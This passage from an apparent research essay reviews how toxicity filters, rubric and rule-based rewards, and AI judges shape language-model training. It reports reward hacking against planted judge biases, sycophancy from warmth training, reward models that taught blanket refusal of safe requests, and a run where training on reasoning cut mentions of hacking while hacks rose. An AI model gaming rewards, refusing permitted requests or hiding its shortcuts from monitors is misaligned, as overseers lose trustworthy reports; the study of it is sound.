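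| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic continuation after a harmless prompt | Toxic continuation after a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters also found that these methods made the text less toxic. But the filters removed far more than abuse. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or higher, so about 24 of every 25 documents that the mildest filter removed scored below 0.5. C4's makers had already dropped pages containing words from a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs, a cruder filter that also removes pages that use those words harmlessly.

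The researchers measured the models' loss on new text. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. The strictest filter raised the loss to about that of an unfiltered model a third the size. On the least toxic documents, loss rose by 0.17, which means the model typically gave the right fragment 16% less probability. On the most toxic documents, it rose by 0.9, which means the model typically gave the right fragment 59% less probability.

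Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but filtering made it worse at the sentences about actresses. The unfiltered model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group in the test, but filtering raised the loss most on that text. Predictions worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in mainstream English, although the dialect already made up only 0.07% of C4's documents and the model already predicted it poorly. The classifier's bias against the dialect probably passed into the model through the choice of documents.

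Filtering also made the score a less useful measure of the toxicity that remained. Human raters judged most of the high-scoring text from the strongly detoxified models to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would mostly have taught the model to avoid such words.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with methods that correct a model after it has been trained, such as further training on harmless comments or steering it away from words that a classifier scores as toxic. They tested GPT-2, a 2019 model, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with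 words such as "gay" or "Muslim". When the researchers increased the strength of another method, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times the perplexity on equivalent mainstream tweets to almost 400 times.

They give two causes. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse targets minorities, so the names of these groups appear often in toxic comments. Better labels would fix the mistakes about dialect, but a classifier could still learn from perfectly labelled comments that the word "Muslim" is a sign of toxicity.

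Today's models are much larger, so these effects may differ in size. But a filter discards the same documents whatever model a developer trains on the rest. A model's loss can also rise only slightly when its output changes a lot. Suppose a filter on a model's output blocks nine in ten texts about actresses. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit on the rise in loss, which in this case is −(ln 0.1)/n per fragment for a text of n fragments. For a text of 100 fragments, the loss rises by at most 0.023 per fragment, which a developer would hardly notice, although the model now writes about actresses far less often.

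### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They trained models with about a billion adjustable weights on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The researchers then tried to make each model less toxic.

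One method was steering. The researchers found directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, and pushed the activity away from toxicity while the model wrote. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups:

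| Correction | Model trained on C4 only | Model trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model. After each type of correction it was less toxic, though only slightly after fine-tuning. Steering helped most when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and helped less at higher proportions.

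Li and colleagues suggest that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. If the model was trained on little abusive text, suppressing "toxicity" also suppresses whatever shares its direction. In a very small artificial model, one type of sequence became less entangled with the others as more examples of it were added. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal activity more accurately after the models were trained on 4chan data.

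Strong steering, however, raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, a large drop in quality. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. The 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts, designed to provoke toxic text (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering or DPO, the 4chan model was less toxic than the C4 model on both sets, at almost the same loss.

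Perspective scored all these outputs, and it produces more false alarms on models that researchers have already detoxified. The study is still good evidence against the assumption that removing bad text always makes a model easier to control. But it doesn't test the web pages with mild toxicity scores that made up most of what the 2021 filters removed. The 4chan model would also be more toxic if a developer released it without correcting it.

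### Many small judgements in place of one

Rewards can go wrong even when the labels behind them are right. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained on human ratings refused every safe request in the test. The ratings were correct, but only a third of the safe requests in the training data came with a badly rated refusal, so most refusals in the reward model's training data were rated as good answers.

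The researchers' alternative was to break the policy into 21 propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request". For each proposition, a language model acting as grader estimates the probability that it is true. These probabilities then adjust the score from an ordinary reward model:

R_total = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

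R_rm is the ordinary reward, φ_i is mainly the grader's probability for proposition i, and w_i is the weight on that proposition. (The sum also includes a few features that combine several propositions.)

Suppose the ordinary reward model gives 2.0 to a refusal that scolds the user and 1.6 to a plain refusal. The grader estimates the probability of judgmental language at 0.9 for the scolding refusal and 0.05 for the plain one, and that probability is added to the reward with a weight of −1.5. The scolding refusal's total is 2.0 − 1.35 = 0.65 and the plain one's is 1.6 − 0.075 ≈ 1.53, so the plain refusal scores higher.

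The researchers did not set the weights by hand. They generated answers of known quality to about 6,700 prompts, and a fitting procedure adjusted the weights to minimise

max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better)

averaged over pairs of answers. This expression is zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. In the example the lead is about 0.88, so the procedure would make the penalty for scolding slightly larger.

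To check the grader, the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and compared its verdicts with their own, one proposition at a time. They did this for graders of four sizes, three of which appear here:

| Proposition | Smallest grader | Second smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a threat | 2.9% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Says it cannot help | 5.6% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Is judgmental | 77.2% | 87.3% | 91.2% |
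| Answers completely and accurately | 37.0% | 61.8% | 82.9% |
| Average of all 21 | 43.8% | 68.1% | 93.6% |

The largest grader was less accurate on "judgmental", which both describes and evaluates, than on threats. It was least accurate on whether an answer was complete and accurate. Raw accuracy, like raw agreement between raters, overstates the grader's skill on rare propositions. The smallest grader was 2.9% accurate on threats. If only 2.9% of the answers contained a threat, a program that labeled every answer a threat would get the same score, and one that never did would be right 97.1% of the time. The researchers had also tuned the grader's prompts on labels from this set, so its accuracy on new answers may be lower.

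The training itself gave a good compromise. Members of the research team, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated three versions:

| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings, after correcting the shortage of bad refusals | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues warn that the method suits behaviour that can be divided into explicit, easily judged rules, and is harder to apply to something like the quality of an essay. Nuance is somewhere in between. A grader can probably tell whether an answer mentions a second point of view, but judging whether the answer treats that view fairly is more like judging whether it is "complete and accurate".

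### How far a bias in the labels gets

Separate weights also let developers see what a reward favours. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 items, each describing a single behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. It uses 89 of these items with three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters.

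Each model wrote several answers to a prompt, scored them on the items, and ranked them according to the constitution. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the item scores to the rankings. They could then change a weight, pick the answer with the highest total for each prompt, and fine-tune the model on those answers.

The reward fitted to the rankings by Google's Gemma gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. This was immediately visible in the fitted weights, but an ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing. The researchers replaced the positive weight with a penalty and asked the trained models to rate poems, mathematical solutions and arguments, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. As the penalty grew, the gap between the two ratings shrank in all three models, even for arguments,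 which the researchers had left out of the training, but it did not disappear.

They also tested whether a bias in preference labels reaches the trained model. The model had to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men to a person whose name and pronouns suggested a gender. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotype. Models trained with standard neural reward models gave more and more stereotyped recommendations, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Models trained with the rubric hardly changed.

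The rubric blocked the bias because no item measures that bias directly. One item covers treating comparable people differently, but it doesn't record which gender benefits, so no weight on it can reward stereotypes in particular. Other biases may get through, since a reward can still pick up a bias through items that correlate with it, as Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, if raters disliked a dialect, an item about clarity might bring some of that dislike into the reward.

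Readable weights also make it very easy to choose a model's politics. By raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones, the researchers moved their models across a political range about as wide as that of the existing models they tested. The change carried over to political topics that weren't in the training. Other weights had side effects. A larger reward for helpfulness made answers more harmful as well as more helpful, and it moved some models to the left. The researchers selected from fixed sets of answers, and they note that reinforcement learning might put more strain on the rubric.

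### Warmer and less accurate

The strongest evidence that improving one quality can damage another concerns warmth, which is similar to Perspective's compassion attribute. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions, included in a 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to preserve all facts while adding empathy, reassurance, informality and validation of the user's feelings. The training used no reward that the models could have learned to game.

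People did find the new models warmer, but the models also made more mistakes:

| Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average, adjusted for model and task | 7.4 |
| Average when the user expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| Average when the user stated a wrong belief | 11.0 |

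The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the adjusted average on questions with nothing added was 7.4 points. That is still a lot, because the original models' error rates on these tasks were between 4% and 35%.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The researchers also trained three of the original models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors.

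The researchers suggest that kindness and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and that models learn from text in which people soften the truth. The rewriting instructions may also have contributed. Feelings and beliefs often appear in the same sentence, so a model that learns to validate a sad user's feelings may also validate the user's beliefs. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewrites with the originals, so they may have missed some that softened facts despite the instructions.

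All five models date from 2024, and deployed models get more elaborate training, but the result still matters for anyone who plans to reward compassion or respect. A developer who measured only warmth and general knowledge would have seen warmth rise and general knowledge mostly hold steady, and would have missed the extra wrong answers to a worried person with a medical question. Rewarding accuracy as well might help, just as a helpfulness reward stopped Phan and colleagues' model from hedging, but Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

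### Showing the score to the model

A developer who knows that a score or label is flawed can add it to the training text instead of using it to filter or reward. Li and colleagues compared their approach with two earlier methods that attach a toxicity label to each text during training, then ask the finished model for non-toxic text. On ToxiGen, the labels roughly halved toxicity, from 41.4 to 22.0 with one method and 19.0 with the other. On the prompts designed to provoke toxic text, they reduced it only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. Unlike filtering, labeling keeps the text in the training data, but a label that wrongly marks a dialect as toxic would still teach the model to avoid that dialect when asked for non-toxic text.

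Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, used labels that describe the evaluator. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on political answers that another model had deliberately slanted, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the slant that the evaluator wanted. After training, the researchers asked for something the model had never seen in training, an unbiased evaluator, and scored it on Anthropic's paired prompts:

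| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 82.0% |
| Trained on slanted answers without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with labels in random order | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels recovered 15 of the 32 points lost by training on the slanted data. Random labels did not help, so the benefit came from what the labels meant. But a developer would do better not to train on the slanted answers at all, unless they taught something else useful. The labelled model did refuse less often than the original (0.5% against 8.7%). The grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the slanted answers, and the researchers treat the numbers as showing only the direction of the effects.

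A second experiment used a faulty reward. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned s points, with s varying between 0.5 and 1.5. If s averaged about 1, a model without access to its value would earn as much on average by accepting every answer as by answering honestly. When labels were included, they indicated how lenient the evaluator would be toward a false answer.

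The researchers then told the trained models that the evaluator would accept no false answers, a setting outside the training range. The rate of false agreement was 21.6% with correct labels, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.4% before training. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. In six of them the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as before. A method this unreliable on one-digit sums isn't ready for political balance, where answers can't be checked by arithmetic.

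### Checking the reward models against people first

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, compared their reward models with human ratings before using them. They wanted a language model to give writers constructive feedback, which they divided into three qualities:

- Priority means that the feedback identifies the story's biggest problem.
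- Specificity means that it fits this story and not just any story.
- Actionability means that following it would improve the story.

They trained a separate reward model for each quality on 1,920 pieces of feedback that people had rated. The reward models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.54 for priority, 0.87 for specificity and 0.65 for actionability. The researchers then used the average of the three scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, and also tried each score alone. Afterwards, five people with writing or editing experience rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5. The table shows these ratings for Google's Gemma 2, beside the reward models' own scores from 0 to 1, averaged over three collections of stories:

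| Reward used in training | Priority, reward model | Priority, people | Actionability, reward model | Actionability, people | Constructiveness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 4.23 | 0.76 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| All three | 0.87 | 4.24 | 0.86 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Actionability only | 0.83 | 4.45 | 0.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Training with all three rewards raised the priority score by 0.20, but people saw no change in priority. Actionability rose in both the automated scores and people's ratings. This fits the earlier check, in which the priority model agreed least with people. Specificity had the most accurate reward model, but people already gave the untrained model 4.81 out of 5 for specificity, so even an accurate reward could raise their ratings only slightly.

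Rewarding actionability alone gave the best human ratings on every quality, including priority. Rewarding priority alone gave the highest priority scores, but a panel of AI judges ranked the resulting feedback last of eight versions on two of the three story collections. The five human raters agreed only moderately (alpha = 0.31), but their average rating has a reliability of about 0.69 by the Spearman-Brown formula, which is high enough to take the larger differences in the table seriously.

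## How models raise the score without the quality

The reward model for priority in story feedback agreed only moderately with people from the start, so its failure in training isn't very surprising. But a score that agrees well with people on ordinary text can also fail once a developer uses it to choose or reward text, because the texts with high scores include some that the score overrates as well as good ones.

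### Picking the best of sixteen

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and a judge scores each one for nuance. Each score is the answer's real nuance plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected lead in score is

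1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a lead is real:

lead in quality = lead in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. The winner scores about 2.5 standard deviations above a typical answer, but only about 1.25 of that is added nuance, and the rest is luck. A developer who reported a gain of 2.5 would therefore be wrong. Selecting with a perfect judge would have gained 1.77, so this judge still delivers 71% of the possible improvement.

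The score also tracks quality less closely among the texts it selects. Across a large collection of such answers, score and quality correlate at 0.71. Among the top-scoring sixteenth, the correlation is about 0.36, because the scores are all high and most of the remaining differences in quality are ones the score doesn't capture. A developer who checks the judge on a random sample will see the 0.71 correlation rather than the weaker one among the texts that a strict filter keeps.

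More candidates give a better winner:

| Answers to choose from | Winner's lead in score | Winner's lead in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

If independent errors of this kind were the only problem, optimizing harder for the score would always improve quality, though by less than the score improved. In experiments, quality often rises for a while and then falls, which independent errors alone can't explain.

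### Why bias does more damage than noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split an AI judge's score into three parts:

score = r + B + ε

Here r is the true reward, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is noise. The paper defines reward hacking as training in which average B rises while average r stays flat or falls.

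In a single round of selection, bias (B) and noise (ε) can do equal damage, since each accounts for part of the winner's lead in score. Over repeated training, noise tends to cancel out, but a bias towards caveats rewards them in every batch, so the model learns to write more of them.

The bias may even be useful at first. Imagine a judge that adds a point for every caveat, and readers who appreciate the first two caveats and find the rest tiresome:

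| Caveats in the answer | Judge's score | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | −6 |

If ordinary answers contain no more than two caveats, the judge ranks them perfectly, so tests on ordinary answers won't reveal the problem. Training can then produce answers with six caveats, which readers like less than answers with none.

Gao and colleagues call this the "extremal" form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is extremal because the relationship between score and quality no longer holds outside the range of the training data. In the "causal" form, the score rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

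### The true score rises, then falls

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring it throughout training, and using human raters that often is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion adjustable weights, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

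The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to suggest progress. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- Choosing the best of n answers: d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d)

In both formulas, d measures how far the model's output has moved from where it started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks, then returns to its starting value at twice that distance, compared with about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

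Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores and a gentler decline in those scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model acted much like stopping training early. It did not produce more real quality for the same amount of drift, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

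Leaving out the reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train directly on preferences, using GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

The gold model is also a simplification. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data, and leaves out any gap between those labels and what people want. That gap could be large for nuance, because raters often disagree about it. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

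### A judge with a planted weakness

With an ordinary AI judge, nobody can observe r and B separately, so a developer who sees the score rise can't tell which one caused it. Wang and colleagues built a setting where they could observe each one separately. One AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a normal rubric. A second judge, which used the same underlying model, checked only whether the answer contained a chosen feature, and added a bonus of 0.5 if it did.

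They used the total as the reward for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained it on two kinds of task: following detailed instructions and answering health questions. For each task they tried four kinds of feature, namely particular words, a fixed layout, a warm tone and praise for the answer itself. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking:

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio early in training |
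|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Stock phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

After these points the reward kept climbing, while the normal judge's score levelled off or fell. The researchers dated the start of hacking to when the average reward exceeded the normal score by about 0.1 and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the top-scoring answers, set between 15% and 30%. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. For the three-part layout, the possible dates ranged from step 301 to step 443, so any single start date for that run is slightly artificial. In each of the health runs, the dates fell within 11 steps of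 one another.

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful answers with how often it appeared in unsuccessful ones, over the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature tended to accompany success. Within each task, the higher the ratio, the sooner the hacking began. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces whatever accompanies good answers, along with the skill that makes them good. Six runs are too few to establish this, but it would be a problem for nuance scores. Caveats and mentions of opposing views accompany nuance in ordinary text, so a classifier relies on them, and a model would probably learn to produce them early.

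The other two runs rewarded a warm tone in the instruction tasks and a fixed layout in the health answers. Wang and colleagues think the model produced the tone and the layout too rarely for training to reinforce them, and that longer training might have changed the result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such explanations.

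A smaller bias delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. In the "feel free" run, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. How fast it then spread seems to have depended more on how easily the model could produce the feature. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The layout was also the only feature that spread slowly once hacking began.

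The hacked models were worse at their tasks than models that had trained on the normal judge alone:

| Training | Instruction benchmark | Health benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Normal judge only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise left both models worse than before any training. Yet on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses an AI judge, the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the normal judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the hacks also worked on Arena-Hard's judge. A developer using Arena-Hard as an independent check would have preferred the hacked model.

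The researchers planted these biases themselves, and a bonus of 0.5 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The study shows how a model exploits a weakness, but not how often ordinary judges have one this large. Other groups have reported self-praise, flattery and excessive length in models trained with ordinary judges. The "normal" score also came from an AI judge. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers from 24 training steps, and their scores were fairly close to the judge's, differing by 0.095 on average.

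### Detecting hacking from the training log

Outside such an experiment, a developer has only the prompts, the answers and the total reward. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that works from these and the rubric. It compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what the shortcut might be, counts how often it appears at different steps, and narrows the search to the stretch where the count rises. They compared it with general coding agents and with a simpler monitor:

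| Detector | Total error in dating the start | Runs missed, of six |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent | 120 steps | 0 |
| General coding agent, same model | 198 steps | 0 |
| General coding agent, Claude Sonnet | 269 steps | 0 |
| General coding agent, Claude Opus | 274 steps | 0 |
| Monitor that reads one step at a time | 217 steps, on three runs | 3 |

The specialised agent was off by 20 steps on average, and 82 of its 120 steps of error came from the layout run, where hacking spread gradually. The simple monitor sampled three answers at each of 16 steps and saw the model's written reasoning, but it missed half the cases. Also showing it the reward did not help. Ending an answer with "feel free to ask" is suspicious only when nearly every answer ends that way.

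The specialised agent was better at identifying when hacking began than what the hack was. In the run that rewarded polite closings, one version of the agent misidentified the hack as comments about the answer itself, and another as length. All six logs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would report hacking in a run that had none.

People can also spot a shortcut quite reliably once they know what to look for. Five of the researchers read 120 answers in random order and marked the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant. They agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, compared with 0.435 for Jigsaw's trained raters when they judged whether comments were constructive. The researchers had an advantage because they had helped to define the shortcuts, but "does this answer praise itself?" is also plainly an easier question than "is this answer well reasoned?"

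### What gaming looks like for nuance, calm and balance

None of the planted features was a measure of nuance or balance. The likely shortcuts for those qualities have varying amounts of evidence behind them:

| Reward | Likely shortcut | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuance | Stock caveats that fit any question | Partly documented. General reward models have produced overcautious answers |
| Low inflammatoriness | Bland wording that leaves out who did what | Inferred from how the score works |
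| Balance | Equally vague sentences for each side | Inferred, though researchers have documented drift towards hedging |

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists known results of optimising too hard against a reward model, including overcautious answers, redundant answers, and answers that copy a good style without the substance. Those reward models were trained on general human preferences. A reward for nuance would probably make overcaution more likely, because caution looks like nuance.

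A stock caveat such as "This depends on your circumstances, and there are several perspectives to consider" would fit equally well in an answer about mortgages or knee surgery. A useful caveat names the circumstance, such as "A fixed rate could cost you more if you sell within two years." Both contain a qualification, so a classifier that responds mainly to hedging words could score them alike. A rubric that penalised hedging would instead favour confident answers to questions that are still open.

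Rewarding a model for calm language could lead it to remove facts along with the anger. One resident wrote that the council knew about the lead pipes in 2019 and "let our kids drink from them." A model could lower the inflammatory score by rewriting this as "Some residents have expressed concerns about historical water quality." That sentence is true, but it omits who knew about the lead and when. The model could keep both facts in calm language, but leaving them out is an easier way to avoid sounding accusatory.

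A model rewarded for balance could learn to write "Supporters believe the policy would bring benefits, while critics worry about its costs." This sentence gives each side equal space, mentions both views and leans neither way, so it satisfies three of the four definitions of balance. A model that gave both sides equally empty responses would also do well on a test of matched requests. Phan and colleagues saw hedging when balance was the only reward, which is good evidence of the general tendency but not of this particular kind of sentence.

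Splitting the quality into a checklist helps only if the list is complete. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France, then places it in Asia, and still gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. In the paper's other example, the rubric asks for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct one would contain, so a wrong definition passes. A balance rubric could have either fault. If it checks whether an answer states the opposing view but not whether it does so accurately, a model can earn the point with a weak version of that view.

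### A gain that shrank under another judge

One way to look for gaming is to score the trained model with a judge that had no part in its training. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, did this after training a small Qwen model on 321 prompts, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria (about seven on average). Gemini 3 Flash provided the reward. On 81 further prompts, the results were:

| | Gemini 3 Flash, the training judge | GPT-5.4-mini, a second judge |
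|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Trained model | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Gain | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Answers with full marks | From 21 to 30 | From 25 to 26 |

The gain shrank by about two-fifths, as one would expect if the model had partly learned what Gemini in particular scores highly. But other explanations are possible. Rao and Callison-Burch generated new answers for the second judge, so both the answers and the judge changed. They also picked the trained model as the best of ten saved versions, using Gemini's scores on the same 81 prompts. This is again choosing a winner by a noisy score, so part of the winner's lead would normally disappear on new answers even with the same judge.

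The second result is also inconclusive by itself. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, answers improved on 25 prompts, got worse on 18 and stayed the same on 38, and the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.243). The probe is therefore consistent with either a real improvement that both judges detect or almost no improvement.

The chosen model's answers were a third shorter than the original's, so it doesn't seem to have raised its score by writing longer answers. In an exploratory breakdown, the largest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while the model continued to fail some criteria about content and facts. A single average over a rubric hides this difference. Further training didn't help, and by step 45 the average score Gemini gave the model had fallen to 0.629. A developer would notice this failure because it lowered the score used as reward, which the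 hacking in Wang and colleagues' runs did not do.

### Less talk of shortcuts, but not fewer shortcuts

Training can also suppress the signs of bad behaviour without reducing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small run that was not part of any production model. In this run, the training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

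| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Words in the reasoning associated with hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop.

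The word count also tracked the behaviour badly. Suppose the 26% rise in suspicious features means that hacks rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. At the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Open hacks would have fallen by only a tenth, so most of the 61% drop in hacking words would have to come from the model using fewer such words rather than hacking less. These numbers are rough, because the suspicious features are themselves an indirect measure. But a developer who monitored only the model's vocabulary would have recorded a large improvement while hacking probably increased.

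Penalties for inflammatory language could fail in a similar way, although Google's run didn't test this. If the classifier responds mainly to insults, a model can stop using them and still write about a group with contempt. The score would then improve most on texts where polite wording makes the contempt harder to notice.

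## When one measure supervises many systems

Perspective was the standard way to measure toxicity for most of the past decade, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (Tech Brew, 2023) reports, citing Jigsaw's head of engineering, Lucy Vasserman, that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. If each developer had trained against a different toxicity classifier, a model that had learned to dodge one classifier's trigger words would have stood out from its competitors.

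The 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed used it for several different jobs:

| Role of Perspective in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline in research on detecting toxicity or hate speech | 83 |
| Grading or testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion for social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| The subject of a critique | 18 |

Researchers had good reasons to choose Perspective. It was free and fast, it covered 18 languages, and Jigsaw documented it better than most companies document their products. Once it was widely used, anyone who wanted to compare a new result with earlier ones needed Perspective scores, even if a better classifier existed.

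### How an error comes to count as success

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the errors did the most damage because the same tool supplied training labels, filtered training data and graded the resulting models. Suppose 1,000 comments in a British collection contain the phrase "you daft sod". The toxicity classifier flags all of them, although the writer is teasing a friend in 900 and being abusive in 100.

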